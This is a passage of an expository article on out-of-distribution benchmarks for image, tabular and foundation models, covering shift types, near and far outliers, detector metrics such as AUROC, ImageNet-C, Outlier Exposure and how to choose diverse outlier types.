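# Out-of-distribution benchmarks with diverse outlier types for testing foundation models

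## What it means to test a model outside its training distribution

An out-of-distribution benchmark tests a machine-learning model on inputs unlike those in its training data. Stop signs show why such a test is useful. A driving system may see many stop signs in training, nearly all upright, on a post, beside a road. If a traffic officer then holds one upside down, the system should ignore it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists more signs that a car should disregard: on a shirt, on the side of a bus, and on an open gate. A system that gets all of these cases wrong can still do very well on a test of ordinary signs, because each case is rare and an ordinary test contains almost none of them.

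An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, or from a statistically equivalent one, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Both terms are therefore relative to a particular training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Foxes, ducks and houses are OOD for it, and so are cats and dogs of breeds missing from the training set. The same fox would be in-distribution for a model trained to classify wildlife.

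There are two main ways for a source to differ. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Under covariate shift only P(X) changes: the inputs look different, and the correct answers follow the same rule. A distorted photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Under semantic shift P(Y) changes too, because the input belongs to a category that the model never learned to name. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use an airplane in front of a cat-dog classifier, which has no correct label to give. (The officer's sign fits this pair of terms rather badly. It is a familiar object, yet the right response to it has changed.)

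Outliers can be near, meaning they closely resemble the in-distribution data, or far, meaning they plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, pictures of bottles and apples are near, and handwritten digits or patches of texture are far. Benchmarks draw the line between near and far differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts an outlier as near if it has only a semantic shift, and as far if it also has an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), also covers a much larger photograph collection with a thousand categories. Meaning was little help in separating near from far outliers for that collection, so *OpenOOD v1.5* groups the outlier sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and its "near" label therefore partly reflects what detectors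 could do in 2023.

An outlier type is a group of OOD inputs that are unusual for the same reason, such as one distortion, one unknown object class or one kind of failure. A test set of ten thousand foggy photographs therefore contains only one outlier type.

### Right answers and alarms

Researchers use the term "OOD" for tests of two different abilities. OOD robustness is the ability to answer correctly on OOD inputs. OOD detection is the ability to recognise that an input is OOD, so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person. A robustness test might use a foggy photograph of a dog and check whether the model answers "dog". A detection test might show an airplane to a model that has no correct label for it and check whether the model flags the image as OOD.

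Robustness scores measure accuracy, so they don't cover inputs that have no correct label, and detection scores don't measure whether the model classifies inputs correctly. The two abilities can also conflict, since robustness requires steady answers under surface changes and detection requires sensitivity to the unfamiliar. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured both on CIFAR-10 in *The Best of Both Worlds*. When the threshold accepted 95% of normal images, a plain classifier also accepted 41.96% of outliers. POEM, a method that adds outlier images to the training, cut that to 3.32%, but accuracy on noisy versions of the ordinary test images fell from 87.35% to 78.89%. Accuracy on the clean images fell by less than two points, so neither the clean test nor the detection test would have revealed much of a problem.

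Their explanation is that such methods train a model to be unsure about outliers, and some outliers resemble noisy pictures of familiar things so closely that the model becomes unsure about those pictures too. One of their experiments supports this well. As they raised the weight of a penalty on confident answers for outliers from zero in steps, the share of outliers that went undetected fell from 35.15% to 5.60%, but the error rate on noisy images rose from 9.55% to 18.53%. Using a different network and different outliers, Li and colleagues also found that training on outliers reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

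The conflict seems avoidable, though it takes both scores to show this. The method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose let through 5.89% of outliers and scored 88.01% on the noisy images, slightly above the plain classifier.

Some inputs, such as a blurry image of a dog, fall between the two tests, and researchers disagree about whether a model should flag them as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes three conventions in use. One counts every covariate-shifted image as OOD, another counts every one as in-distribution, and a third counts as in-distribution only the shifted images that the classifier gets right. The choice matters because, according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistook shifted images of known classes for outliers. Those detections count as correct under the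 first convention and as errors under the second. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging some shifted images, because covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. That seems right, so anyone building a detection benchmark has to choose a convention before computing any score.

### Scoring a detector

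A detector typically gives each input a score, higher for stranger inputs, and flags those above a threshold. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because when one class is far more common than the other, always guessing the common class gets high accuracy. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores above a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

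Suppose four outliers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal inputs score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes 16 pairs of one outlier and one normal input. The outliers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four normal inputs, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The outlier therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

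Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of outliers a detector catches when it may flag no more than a chosen share of normal inputs. If it may flag no normal inputs, the threshold must be above 0.7, and the detector catches two of the four outliers, a recall of 50%. If it may flag one normal input in four, the threshold can drop to just above 0.5, and recall rises to 75%.

A second detector might give the outliers the same scores but give the four normal inputs scores of 0.85, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2. It would also put 13 pairs in the right order, for the same AUROC of 0.81. It catches only one of the four outliers if no false alarms are allowed, but all four if one normal input in four can be flagged. Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate, and AUROC doesn't show this difference between them.

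In practice, users can tolerate few false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 500 false alarms for each outlier. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues call for detectors with high recall and few false alarms because operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them.

Published papers more often report a related number, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal images as the positives, so the number is the share of outliers the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal images. Subtracting it from 100% gives recall at a 5% false-alarm rate. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats outliers as the positives, so the number is the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of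 outliers. With the true positive rate set to 100% instead of 95%, the second detector above gets 75% under the 2017 paper's definition and 25% under OpenOOD's. AUROC is the same under both, which is one good reason for its popularity.

The near-far distinction also has a large effect on scores. For a classifier of everyday photographs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 on near outliers and 0.85 on far ones. ASH, a newer method, reached 0.96 on the far outliers but only 0.78 on the near ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats because it did not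 need them to tell the training classes apart.

### ImageNet-C, the model for later tests

Much of the later work on OOD robustness follows a pattern set by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand object categories with about 1.2 million training images, and took the validation photographs, which researchers hold back for testing. A program then applied 15 corruptions to them, in four groups:

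- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness)
- digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

ImageNet-C includes each corruption at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity, so each fog cloud is unique to its image. The distorted photographs needed no new labels, because each has the same label as the clean original.

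Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers to train on ImageNet and on other data, even with other distortions, but discourage training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions and want anyone who does so to state it. Earlier studies supported this rule by finding that a network trained on one type of blur does not cope with other blurs. Training on the test's own distortions would therefore make a network look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions, one for each group, such as a spatter of rain or mud on the lens.

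The mean corruption error compares a network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each of 15 corruptions, one adds up the network's error rates over five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The score is the average of these ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet gets 100. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, got 76.7. On a relative measure that counts only the errors that corruptions add to each network's error on clean photographs, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It did better on corrupted photographs, such as foggy ones, because it was more accurate on photographs in general. Later work on effective robustness tries to separate robustness from this general accuracy.

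*SwordBench* (2026) still draws on ImageNet-C but leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, the example is no longer covariate shift in any useful sense, because the image no longer shows what the label describes.

### What foundation models change

Everything so far assumes a training set that someone can inspect. The networks in the 2019 experiments were trained on clean ImageNet photographs, so a researcher could be fairly confident that the training set contained no synthetic frost. A foundation model is trained on very broad data, often much of the web, and then used for many tasks. The web contains photographs of real fog, sketches of dogs, photographs of people in stop-sign shirts, and copies of old tests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and OOD "blurry"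 for language models trained on data at this scale.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that many developers do not disclose their training data or document only part of it, which prevents testers from fully comparing it with the test data. They add that these models are trained in stages on different data, starting with a broad collection of text or images, followed by examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually people's preferences between answers. An input can be in-distribution for one stage and OOD for another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may involve only familiar code but differ from every instruction used in training. If the model fails on that request, the cause is difficulty following the instruction, not a lack of programming knowledge.

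Language models often have no fixed list of categories either, so semantic shift is harder to define precisely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes shifts in the goals and protocols of an interaction as well as in its inputs. It treats OOD robustness in foundation models as something to monitor continually, since a single score cannot establish it. That is sound advice for a company with a deployed model, but test builders still need items that the model has not been exposed to, and with foundation models they need evidence that the items are new.

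Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that more data alone would not make models robust to rare events, since models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data were still not robust to rare road scenes. They called for benchmarks that stress-test systems to find their breaking points, using new, unusual and extreme shifts, especially ones that are hard even for humans. They aimed for better than human performance because people also cope badly with rare, high-impact events, such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They wanted benchmarks to favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones, and accepted simulated data if it kept the structure of real rare events.

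Testing a model outside its training distribution is demanding, partly because a shift that is extreme for one model may be mild for its successor, so a description of the shift as extreme can become outdated. Accuracy can also drop sharply simply because items are unanswerable or mislabeled. ImageNet-C partly avoids this second problem because the clean photograph determines the right answer, even where a person would struggle to see it in the corrupted version. An unfamiliar object or a strange road scene has no clean original, and the harder an item is for humans, the less their agreement helps verify its label.

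## How tests with few outlier types mislead

Suppose a benchmark contains two outlier types, and a detector catches 98% of one and 96% of the other, a mean of 97%. On six further types, the same detector catches 60%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0%. Its mean over all eight types is 41%.

More images of the original two types would not have exposed the problem. With 1,000 images of each, the 95% confidence interval around the 97% catch rate extends about 0.75 points either way, and with 100,000 of each it extends less than 0.1 points. But the interval only applies to new images of the same two types, so even if it is very narrow, the catch rate on a third type could still be 0%. For a claim about outliers in general, the sample size is two, and the number of types needed depends on how varied they are.

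Gaps like this can arise because a detector's method happens to suit the outliers in the test, or because something in the training resembles them.

### Detectors suit some outliers better than others

Detectors use different rules for what counts as strange. The simplest, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags an input when the classifier has low confidence in its top answer. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest training class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. An outlier that looks strange by MSP can easily look ordinary by Mahalanobis distance, or the reverse.

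In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared these two detectors with ODIN, which adjusts the input and rescales the confidence, and with their new method, POD, which uses distances to stored training images. They tested 16 pairs of training and outlier sets, with the same network throughout and no outliers for training or tuning. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest, beating MSP on 14 pairs and both ODIN and POD on 12.

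The paper's title seems a little strong for that result, since Mahalanobis clearly won more often. But a small benchmark could easily give a different impression. If someone compared Mahalanobis with ODIN on two of the 16 pairs, drawn at random, there would be a 55% chance that Mahalanobis won both, a 40% chance that each won one, and a 5% chance that ODIN won both. Researchers promoting a new method also don't choose their pairs at random. Which method won more often also depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 pairs, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the large amount of data needed to estimate how features vary together.

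Two toy datasets show how such reversals happen. In both, the inputs are points in a plane, and a straight line separates two classes of normal points perfectly. One detector uses the confidence of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

With two classes and a straight boundary, the classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is proportional to the point's distance from the boundary. Confidence is 0.88 at m = 2 and 0.99995 at m = 10. It therefore keeps rising as a point moves away from the boundary, even in regions with no training data.

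In one toy dataset, the outliers lie far from both the classifier's decision boundary and every normal point. The classifier is more confident about each outlier than about any normal point, so the confidence detector ranks every outlier as more normal than every normal point and has an AUROC of 0. The distance detector ranks them all correctly and has an AUROC of 1.

In the other toy dataset, the outliers lie closer to the boundary than the normal points do, so the model is less confident about them and the confidence detector has an AUROC of 1. The distance detector has an AUROC of 0.325, well below chance, because a few stray training points sit right beside the outliers, while most of the normal points are spread out. A typical outlier is therefore closer to a training point than a typical normal input is.

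An AUROC of 0 may look easy to fix, since reversing the score would make it perfect. But reversing it would ruin the same detector on the other dataset, and a user who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't tell which version to use. (The linear classifier labels all normal test points correctly in both cases, so ordinary accuracy offers no hint.)

Tajwar and colleagues designed these datasets to produce failures, so the datasets don't show how common such failures are. Müller and Hein (2024) give a realistic case in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. They tested 296 image classifiers on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs with many near outliers, and on synthetic noise images that should be easy to recognise as far outliers. Mahalanobis detectors on networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet did best on NINCO, with false positive rates below 30% (lower is better).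 Yet some of these detectors had false positive rates between 20% and 80% on the noise images. A small change in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, could cause this. For most of the networks, a learning rate of 0.01 in the last stage of training gave a false positive rate of about 0% on the noise, while a learning rate of 0.03 never gave one below 30%.

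These results are good evidence that a detector that works well on near outliers can still fail on far ones. A benchmark with only near outliers would have missed these failures.

### When training resembles the test

Many methods for making image classifiers more robust add altered copies of the training images, a technique called data augmentation. Researchers usually follow ImageNet-C's rule of leaving the benchmark's own corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that this isn't enough, because an augmentation can produce nearly the same picture as a corruption by different means. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph gives something close to motion blur. In a small trial, networks trained with such geometric changes did much better on motion blur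 than a plain network, although none had trained on motion blur, while networks trained with colour changes gained nothing.

To measure this resemblance, they represented each image operation by its average effect on a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Here t is the operation, such as a blur, and g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer of a network with only routine training. Operations with similar effects lie close together in this space. An augmentation method produces many random alterations, so Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 and measured the distance from the corruption's average position to the closest sample. They call this the minimal sample distance.

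They used the closest alteration rather than the average one because of another trial, in which they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels). The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so a few similar examples are apparently enough to keep the error low.

The measure predicted errors well. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine common image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The measure failed for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies a lot between ordinary images.

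They then built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the image, and kept the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with default training would make about as many errors as before, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods did. The resulting benchmark is ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "C-bar". Error rates for the ImageNet networks were as follows, in per cent:

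| Training method | What it adds to training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Routine changes only | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | Edits chosen by an automatic search | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | Overlaid mixtures of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs repainted in other styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
| DeepAugment | Distortions made inside another network | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 |
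| ANT | Noise learned to cause errors | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | Square patches of random noise | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both of these | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix still beat default training by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian beat it by only 1.1. Patch Gaussian adds noise to training images, which helps with noisy test images, and ImageNet-C contains quite a lot of those. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix lost as many points as Patch Gaussian but was still the best method by some margin, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C carried over to the new corruptions.

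Resemblance between training and test explains these results much better than the possibility that the new corruptions are harder in some way that default training doesn't reveal. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as their architecture or more training data. Three of the five made fewer errors on the new benchmark, and the largest increase was 1.1 points.

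Even in a test with 10 corruptions, two of them, blue sample noise and checkerboard, accounted for almost all of the remaining advantage of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment over default training. Without those two, their errors would have been 57.2% and 57.3%, against 57.4% for default training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating each corruption as a single data point. ImageNet-C then has only 15 data points, and several augmentation methods train on only about 10 basic operations. By that count, robustness researchers have been working with tiny datasets and should hold out some corruptions, as they would hold out images.

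### Larger benchmarks

Both Tajwar and colleagues' pairs and some of the corruption experiments involve small images, so it is worth asking if the inconsistency fades in bigger comparisons. Zhang and colleagues supply one of the largest in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which covers about 40 methods. They found no single winner across its four training sets. Three of the detectors show how far the order can change, here measured by AUROC:

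| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| KNN | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

ASH, which removes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before scoring an input, did better than any other add-on detector on ImageNet but far worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. KNN, which measures the distance to similar training images, beat plain confidence on CIFAR-10 but fell behind it on ImageNet's near outliers. These reversals can't be attributed to the outliers alone, because the training set and the network also changed.

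Zhang and colleagues surveyed the settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of training and outlier sets, so authors have been free to choose favourable tests. Most outlier sets in the literature would count as far outliers in their benchmark, which may be why detectors have improved faster on far outliers than on near ones.

They also ran a first test of two foundation models, CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Both used the same type of network as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Without further training, CLIP detected far outliers much better than the ordinary classifier, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on top, beat the ordinary classifier on both. A benchmark with only far outliers would have made CLIP look like an unqualified improvement.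 Only two basic detectors were compatible with CLIP used this way, so it might do better with a more suitable one. Müller and Hein's results suggest that the choice of detector matters a lot. On networks that started from CLIP, detectors based on internal features commonly had false positive rates above 90%, and those based on the classifier's outputs worked best. It is also uncertain whether these "outliers" were new to models trained on so much data.

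*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. It used eight outlier sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic. Because the architecture and training images stayed the same, the comparison is better controlled than one between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Again, no detector was best in every case. The category of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

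A category that is hard for every detector adds to that 34% without changing which detector is best, but the figure does mean that an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which outliers produced it. Another 21% of the variation came from the particular combination of network and detector. Several detectors, including ASH, did best or nearly best on the standard version of the network, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. A benchmark with many outlier types can apparently still mislead if it includes only one network.

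A new set of outliers can also change the rankings. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its outliers from ImageNet's own validation photographs. The network that did best on other outlier sets had an average false positive rate of 21.2% on those sets and 65.0% on this one. Of the 21 detectors, the weakest on the new set were those that reshape a network's activity, as ASH does. Detectors from the Mahalanobis family were best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network.

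The inconsistency extends beyond everyday photographs. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), recent medical and industrial benchmarks show that detectors' performance varies widely outside the settings in which they were developed. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, every detector that used no labelled failures had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. The best of them still exceeded 0.55 in 13.5% of settings, or about 36, so a test on only a few of those would have made it look modestly successful.

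### Outlier Exposure

Some detectors resemble the test by design, because they train on outliers. The best-known method is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. It shows a classifier extra images from outside its classes and penalises it for having a preference among the classes. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes it, the penalty is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answer and an even spread over all C classes:

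penalty = −(1/C) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_C]

With ten classes, a classifier that gives each a probability of 10% gets the lowest possible penalty, 2.30. One that gives 91% to "truck" and 1% to each of the others gets 4.15. Training with this penalty is meant to make the classifier unsure about outliers it hasn't trained on as well, so that its low confidence can be used to detect them.

Outlier Exposure works extremely well on the usual benchmarks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 against six common outlier sets. Outlier Exposure had an average AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.944 for ordinary training with the same scoring rule. One of the six sets was a resized version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes that version because obvious artefacts in its images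 make detection trivial.

Wang and colleagues then used a larger benchmark that includes unfamiliar categories of objects, birds, cars and aircraft, as well as corrupted images and artistic renditions of familiar categories. Ordinary training now had an average AUROC of 0.83. Outlier Exposure had 0.79 when its extra images came from Places, a collection of scenes, and less when they came from YFCC15M, about 15 million web photographs. With Places, Outlier Exposure did slightly better than ordinary training on unfamiliar categories of ImageNet objects but much worse on unfamiliar birds.

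Their explanation is that the extra training images were very similar to the test outliers in the small benchmark. When they searched all the training images for the closest matches to an outlier from that benchmark, the matches came from the extra images. This was not consistently true for the large benchmark. Using two measures of distance, they also found that detection got worse as the extra images became less similar to the test outliers. That correlation could have other causes, but they also kept the small benchmark and changed only the extra images. Outlier Exposure did worse when the far larger YFCC15M replaced the original 300,000 random images, which suggests that the amount and breadth of outlier data matter less than its similarity to the test outliers.

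*OpenOOD v1.5* adds a case in which the training and test outliers shared no categories. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 0.883 on near outliers, against 0.803 for plain confidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resembled one of the two near test sets. On far outliers, Outlier Exposure scored 0.814, slightly less than KNN, which trains on no outliers. Li and colleagues likewise found that Outlier Exposure helped with most of their outlier sets but not with handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Separating the categories is still worthwhile, because they overlapped in the first version of *OpenOOD* and made part of the test an ordinary classification problem.

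Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of training on outliers disappears when the outliers are unfamiliar. They fitted scoring rules to several outlier sets, then tested each rule on new images from those sets and on a set left out of the fitting. On ImageNet, a detector that needs no outliers had an average AUROC of 0.891, while a linear rule fitted to the network's features reached 0.989 on familiar outlier sets but only 0.917 on unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.808, and the fitted rule scored 0.945 on familiar sets and 0.747 on unfamiliar ones. Training on outliers therefore made detection of unfamiliar outliers worse on CIFAR-100, but the usual test on new images from the same sets would have shown a large improvement.

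In feature space, the normal images can be treated as one cloud of points and an outlier set as another. A linear rule fitted to that set separates the clouds along the line between their centres, so the separation is the distance D between the centres, relative to the spread of the clouds. A rule fitted to other outlier sets uses their average direction instead. If that direction differs by an angle θ, the separation on the first set falls to D cos θ, a loss of D(1 − cos θ).

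For example, a D of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of about 0.91 for rules that couldn't distinguish which class an image resembled, which lowers the AUROC only to 0.90. For rules that could, the average was about 0.42, which lowers it to 0.72. Such a rule might learn that outliers tend to resemble trucks, which doesn't help if the next set resembles cats. The formula strictly applies only to linear rules, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses over 274 combinations of network and features. Choosing a single setting on a separate outlier set caused no such loss, so limited tuning is less of a worry.

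The benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reduces the resemblance by allowing only far outliers in training when the test uses near ones, and vice versa.

### When a narrow test is enough

A detector only needs to catch the kinds of outliers it will encounter in use. If only two kinds of defect ever occur on a production line, the hypothetical detector's 97% is the right figure, and its failure on six other types is irrelevant. It would also make sense to train the detector on examples of both defects. Tajwar and colleagues similarly concluded from their results that OOD detection in general is too broad a problem and that researchers should look for more specific settings in which methods perform consistently.

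The argument is sound if the list of expected outliers is nearly complete and the test contains the same types. A few omissions may have little effect on the overall detection rate. If the two known types make up 99% of the outliers that the invented detector meets, and the other six types share the remaining 1% equally, it will catch about 96% of all outliers. But the overall rate is the wrong measure if the outliers in that 1% are the dangerous ones, which they may be.

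A nearly complete list of the outliers to expect is hard to compile. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a study of plant disease classifiers, includes a detector trained on labelled examples of the expected outliers, but treats its result as a rough upper limit on performance because such knowledge is hard to get in practice. Even a production line may be less predictable than it seems. Krumpl and colleagues give the example of a food-sorting system that encounters an unexpected foreign material, possibly an allergen.

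*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes methods that paste pictures of likely obstacles, which it calls "known unknowns", into road scenes during training, in the hope that the model will also recognise obstacles that nobody thought to include. There has been little research on how the choice of pictures affects this. Testing whether the model recognises other obstacles requires kinds that were left out of training, because a test on the same kinds can only show that it recognises those.

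## Choosing the outlier types and deciding how many

A list of outlier types can only be complete for a particular claim. "On an almond line, this sorting machine rejects nearly everything that isn't an almond" is a better starting point than "The model is robust", which is too vague to produce any list. The almond claim specifies a system, a use and the required behaviour, which here is flagging outliers rather than staying accurate on them.

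That claim determines much of the list of outlier types. Peanuts, stones and broken glass belong on it because they can turn up among nuts, and so do faults in the machine's camera. Photographs of beaches don't, because the camera only photographs things falling off a chute. If the claim were instead that the machine grades almonds correctly while a lamp is failing, peanuts would be excluded because they have no correct almond grade, and the list would consist of images of almonds that look dim or discoloured.

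If the builder can't obtain an important type, they should narrow the claim. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise limits robustness claims about systems that learn by trial and error to the conditions that researchers evaluated. For example, if nobody tested broken glass, the claim should leave it out, however well the machine did with stones.

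### A working grid

Four properties separate most candidate types: the source of the shift, its distance from the training data, its severity, and whether it does any harm. For the almond line, a grid might look like this:

| Source of the shift | Near | Far | What severity means | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Swapped colour channels | An all-black image | Share of the image affected | Dead pixels in the background |
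| Distortion | Slight blur | Noise that hides the object | Amount of blur or noise | Blur that leaves an almond recognisable |
| New object | A blanched peanut | A cigarette butt | Size of the foreign piece | A safe almond variety missing from training |
| New context | Two almonds touching | Almonds in a plastic bag | How much the surroundings change | An almond at an odd angle |
| New task | Grading almonds by a new standard | Sorting coffee beans | How much the rules change | An old grade with a new name |

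The last row hardly matters for a system that does only one task, but it might be the longest row for a language model, since users constantly give such models new tasks.

An outlier can differ from the training data in appearance or in meaning. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define near outliers as those that look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far outliers as those that differ in both. Recording both is useful because meaning alone predicts difficulty poorly. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested detectors on almonds and other small objects, counting other foods as near and non-food as far. With a threshold that accepted 95% of almonds, their best detector missed 79.4% of blanched peanuts, which are near outliers, but 90.6% of wood pellets, which are far outliers that a person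 would easily tell from almonds.

Benchmarks need several levels of severity because detection doesn't always get steadily worse as severity increases. When Krumpl and colleagues added noise of five strengths to the almond test, detection generally got worse, but a nearest-neighbour detector got better at recognising far outliers at the two highest strengths.

The harmless examples expose a detector that flags anything unusual. Such a detector would score very well on a test with only harmful outliers, but in use it would throw away good almonds. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, also includes harmless outliers. Rows can be split further, since *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and remedies differ even within one type of shift. For instance, software may be able to clean up a noisy image, but someone has to replace a dead lamp.

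Some shifts don't fit the grid because no single input is odd. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) includes label shift, in which only the proportions of the classes change. In its test with handwritten digits, roughly 34% of the images show a zero and 2% show each of 7, 8 and 9. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes correlation shift, in which a misleading pattern in the training data changes or reverses. If all the damaged almonds in training happened to be dusty, the model might classify a clean damaged almond as sound. The "new context" row could include that almond only if somebody has noticed the pattern.

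### What an empty row hides

ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets from 2022, has been the standard test for outlier detectors on tables of numbers, such as bank transactions or machine readings, and it is a good example of a benchmark that lacks some outlier types. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) were puzzled that a simple method from 2000, which measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, came second on ADBench in a comparison with more than 20 others. They showed mathematically that the winning method ranks points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. Another strong method had been trained only on simulated data, with outliers made by increasing the spread of the normal data.

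They concluded that ADBench mostly contains global outliers, which stand out on many features at once. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the kind of outlier from which methods do well. If they are right, ADBench would be missing outliers whose values are each ordinary but strange in combination, like an adult who is 1.95 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms.

Their own benchmark has 2,446 datasets, of which 800 are simulated, with 160 for each of five outlier types:

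- Subspace outliers vary too much on some of the features.
- Measurement outliers start with a shock to one variable, which spreads to the variables that depend on it.
- Structural outliers come from breaking or reversing a causal link between variables.
- Probabilistic outliers have some features pushed towards the ends of their ranges.
- Dependence outliers lose the usual relation between features, without any value having to be extreme.

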